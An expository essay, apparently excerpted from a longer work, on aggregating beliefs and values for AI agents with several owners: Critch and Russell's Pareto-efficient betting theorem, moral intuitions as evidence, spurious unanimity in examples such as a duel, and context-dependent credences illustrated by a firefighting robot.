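Research on agents that serve several people suggests a way to learn without giving up Pareto efficiency. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from the whole cake. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead commits to giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so the commitment is a Pareto improvement on the even split.

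No fixed weights would produce this policy. If Alice's utility has weight *r* and Bob's has 1 − *r*, then whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it to Bob when *r* is below 1/3, splits it when *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice when *r* is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break ties, but one of them would still expect no more than 20.

Critch and Russell prove a general result about such cases, which Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, develop into a design for agents with several owners. Let *w*ⱼ be party *j*'s initial weight and *P*ⱼ(*o*) the probability that party *j* gave to the observations *o*. After observing *o*, a Pareto-efficient policy takes the action that maximizes

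Σ *w*ⱼ*P*ⱼ(*o*)*E*ⱼ[*u*ⱼ | *o*],

where *E*ⱼ[*u*ⱼ | *o*] is the utility that party *j* would expect from the action, by that party's own beliefs.

When lotteries are available, an efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, calculated before any observation. Each party's expected utility is an average over the possible observations, weighted by how likely that party thinks each one is. Since the policy can respond to each observation separately, it maximizes the sum by maximizing the part for each observation. In the part for observation *o*, party *j*'s utility is multiplied by *w*ⱼ*P*ⱼ(*o*), which is the party's weight in the sum times the probability it assigns to *o*.

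Suppose two parties start with weights of 0.5 each, and the agent observes something that one predicted with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent now has a cake to divide, giving it all to the better predictor scores 0.8 × 30 = 24, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to the other party scores 6. A second observation predicted with the same probabilities would move the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06. If the parties share all their beliefs, the weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's.

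The arithmetic is that of Bayes' theorem, but it determines whose utility counts as well as what the agent should believe. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, interprets it as settling a bet. Two owners of a robot who disagree about a fact can bet influence over what the robot does, just as they could bet money. If both would welcome another such bet, the robot's policy isn't yet Pareto-efficient. Desai and colleagues also built a simple agent and observed it settling bets in this way.

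Bob may regret the bet, because if the robot sees a red cake, giving it all to Alice leaves him 20 points worse off than an even split would. A robot that applied the Pareto-only rule at that moment, with the even split as its baseline, would refuse to give Alice the whole cake. The rule permits the bet only if the robot applies it to whole policies, uses expected scores and then keeps to the policy it chose. Critch and Russell add that the owners must still be willing to honour the contract once they know who has won.

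Critch points out other limits. Since efficiency doesn't guarantee fairness, the theorem doesn't protect Bob unless someone separately considers what he could get without an agreement. It also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knew that Bob had already glimpsed the cake, she would want to find out what he saw before betting against him. And if the robot has to learn the owners' beliefs from their reports, the owners may have a reason to misreport them.

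### Moral intuitions as evidence

Critch also considers treating each weight as a credence in a combined view of how the world works and what is worth pursuing. He finds this somewhat unnatural, since many people think mixing facts and values this way is a mistake. But he notes that many people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world.

Hänni and Popper apply the theorem to moral theories that agree about all ordinary facts but differ about which moral intuitions a person will have. An efficient policy then multiplies each theory's initial weight by the probability the theory assigned to the intuitions she has had so far. If her initial weights are her credences, the policy is MEC with Bayesian updating.

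Suppose a diner starts with credence 0.05 in the animal-inclusive theory, which counts animals equally. In the meat case, eating meat has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so under MEC she eats it. She then thinks about how the animal died and has a strong intuition that killing it was wrong. Suppose this intuition had a probability of 0.8 if the animal-inclusive theory is true and 0.2 if the human-only theory is true. Her credence in the animal-inclusive theory rises to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or about 0.17. Eating meat now has an expected choiceworthiness of about −7.4, so under MEC she should stop. Under the Pareto-only rule, she would keep whichever habit she had.

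This assumes that intuitions are evidence about morality, an idea Hänni and Popper take from Nick Beckstead. Someone who believes in moral facts can treat her intuitions as imperfect measurements of them. Hänni and Popper suggest that someone who doesn't could treat them as measurements of her own deeper preferences. But a diner might think that her intuition comes entirely from her upbringing, and that she would have it whichever theory was true. The theorem doesn't settle whether she is right, but if she believes this, the two probabilities would be equal and her credences wouldn't change.

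Even if intuitions are evidence, it is easy to overcount them. Hänni and Popper imagine someone who has an intuition against eating meat at dinner and another against eating it as a late-night snack. If she treated these as independent, her credence would rise from 0.05 to about 0.46, and a few more such intuitions would make her nearly certain. But if a bias produced the first intuition, it probably produced the second too, so the second adds little evidence. She therefore needs a view about how the errors in her intuitions are correlated, and the theories may disagree about that as well.

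The theorem doesn't require an agent to learn, either, since following one theory forever is Pareto-efficient. Always following whichever theory is currently most probable usually isn't, because the agent may follow each theory when the stakes are mainly under the other.

If moral evidence works as Hänni and Popper assume, a follower of the Pareto-only rule can learn by planning ahead. Suppose the foundation considers a policy of commissioning the study and then adopting B if the result favours the first theory and A if it favours the second. If the first theory is true, the policy's expected score on it is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91. If the second is true, the policy's expected score on that theory is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95. Measured this way, the policy is a Pareto improvement on the current plan, on C and on D, but not on A. The foundation may therefore end up with B if it commits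 to the policy before seeing the result. An argument that nobody had planned for would still not affect the foundation's choice.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The study policy does well on both theories partly because the theories imply different predictions about the result. When people agree on a plan because they make different predictions, their agreement may be spurious. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each gives winning a utility of 1, calling off the duel 0 and losing −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is at least 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1. By their own beliefs, the duel is therefore a Pareto improvement on calling it off.

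They can't both be right. If *q* is the first man's chance of winning, the duel is worth 6*q* − 5 to him and 1 − 6*q* to his opponent. The first man expects to gain only if *q* is above 5/6, and his opponent only if *q* is below 1/6, so on any single estimate of *q*, at least one of them should back out.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the general form. Suppose that one option leads to outcome *c* if an event *E* happens and to *c*′ if it doesn't, and that another option does the reverse. A person's expected gain from choosing the first option over the second is

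(2*P*(*E*) − 1)(*u*(*c*) − *u*(*c*′)).

If two people disagree about whether *E* is more likely than not, and also about which outcome is better, each factor has opposite signs for the two people but the product has the same sign, so they favour the same option for opposite reasons. Mongin shows that, on standard assumptions about rational choice, any two people with different probabilities and opposite rankings of some pair of outcomes will have infinitely many such spurious agreements.

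This is a problem for the sufficiency claim, under which an agent may make any Pareto improvement. An agent serving both gentlemen could arrange the duel and justify it on the grounds that neither objected.

### Which agreements should count

Gilboa and colleagues propose respecting unanimity only for choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that a society that does this must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a weighted sum of their probabilities. If it weighted the duellists' probabilities equally, it would give each man an even chance and an expected utility of −2, so it would reject the duel. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) explain that, without some restriction, differences in both tastes and beliefs make it impossible to combine people's preferences while respecting every unanimous one.

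Even shared probabilities can mislead. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn that contains few white balls, see only their own ball, and put it back. Suppose that a tenth of the balls are white and both people draw one. Each thinks the other probably drew a black ball, so each gives a probability of only 0.1 to the event that the number of white balls drawn is even. An observer who hears both estimates can work out that both people drew white balls, so the event they thought unlikely has certainly happened. If they had told each other their estimates, they would have realized this too. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the 2004 restriction, which can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know.

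Another proposal counts agreement only when people share the same tastes. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls this the common-taste Pareto principle and explains that it requires society's probabilities to be a mixture of its members' probabilities. The principle doesn't count the two men's agreement to duel, because they want opposite results. It doesn't help with the urn, because any mixture of 0.1 and 0.1 is 0.1, which is far from the right answer.

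Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a weaker test. Everyone affected must prefer the change, and there must be some single belief on which they would all still prefer it, even if nobody holds that belief. In one of their examples, Agnes thinks that her start-up has a 90 per cent chance of success, while Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is 30 per cent. Barry puts up $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. Any shared probability above 1/6 would make the deal attractive to both, so it passes the test despite their disagreement. The duel fails, and so does a simple bet on the price of oil. The test also has the practical advantage that nobody needs to find out what people really believe.

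Alice and Bob's cake policy fails this test too. If *q* is the probability of a red cake, Alice prefers the bet to an even split only when *q* is above 2/3, and Bob only when *q* is below 1/3. The shifting weights that the theorem requires for Pareto efficiency can therefore produce the kind of agreement that this test is meant to exclude. It seems best to let two adults bet over a cake. Such a bet is much less attractive for a powerful AI system that serves two countries, one of Critch's examples, because people in one country could lose most of their influence over the system when their government makes a bad forecast.

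The foundation's study policy can also fail the test. If *q* is the probability that the study favours the first theory, the policy scores 1 + 9*q* on that theory and 4 − 5*q* on the second. Both scores exceed D's score of 3 only if *q* is more than 2/9 and less than 1/5, which is impossible. But this doesn't seem to be a reason for the foundation to stay with D. The duellists contradict each other, whereas the foundation can consistently believe that the study will favour whichever theory is true. This involves no mistake, so the objection to spurious unanimity doesn't extend from people to theories.

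### Credences that depend on the action

The final decision can also go against a unanimous preference when credences vary with the circumstances. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that an AI system shouldn't simply use credences that people reported in response to generic dilemmas. For instance, a robot with little time or computing power might give less weight to theories that require it to predict distant consequences. They let the robot adjust its credences separately for each action, because a theory may be easier to apply to one action than to another.

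In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either the insulin in the left room, which many patients may need if the blockade lasts, or an unconscious patient in the right room. The robot has credence 0.6 in act utilitarianism, under which it would judge each action by its consequences, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, under which it would follow rules where they exist and calculate consequences where they don't. The left room scores one point higher than the right under both theories.

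The robot's calculations are unreliable, so it multiplies its credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever the theory's evaluation depends on those calculations. Two-level utilitarianism's evaluation of the right room keeps a factor of 1 because it comes from a simple rule about saving lives. For the left room, the products are 0.06 and 0.04, which rescale to the original 0.6 and 0.4 so that they add up to 1. For the right room, the products are 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87.

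| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Score on two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credence in act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted credence in two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness with original credences | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Expected choiceworthiness with adjusted credences | 2.2 | 2.61 |

After the adjustment, MEC sends the robot to the right room, although both theories score the left room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an action must rank higher overall if every theory scores it higher. The violation comes from using different credences for different actions. With one set of credences for both rooms, the left room would always score exactly one point higher.

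Szabo and Modgil defend the result by comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears within groups disappears or reverses in the total. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The comparison explains how the reversal can happen, but it doesn't show that the robot should trust the reversal. At Berkeley, the overall rate was misleading for anyone who wanted to know whether departments were treating women unfairly.

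The reversal also depends on where each theory's scale starts. If act utilitarianism scored the rooms 4 and 3 instead of 1 and 0, its margin in favor of the left room would be the same, but the left room would now win by 4 to 3 even with the adjusted credences. The adjustment also doesn't penalize the left room, even though both evaluations of it are unreliable, because equal reductions cancel out when the robot rescales its credences.

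A better approach is probably to let the robot's doubts about its predictions change the scores. The robot hesitates because the blockade may end soon, and whether it will is a question of fact, not of which theory is true. If that possibility lowered the left room's score by two points on both theories, the left room would score −1 and 2, and the right room would score 0 and 3. Saving the patient would then be a Pareto improvement on saving the insulin.
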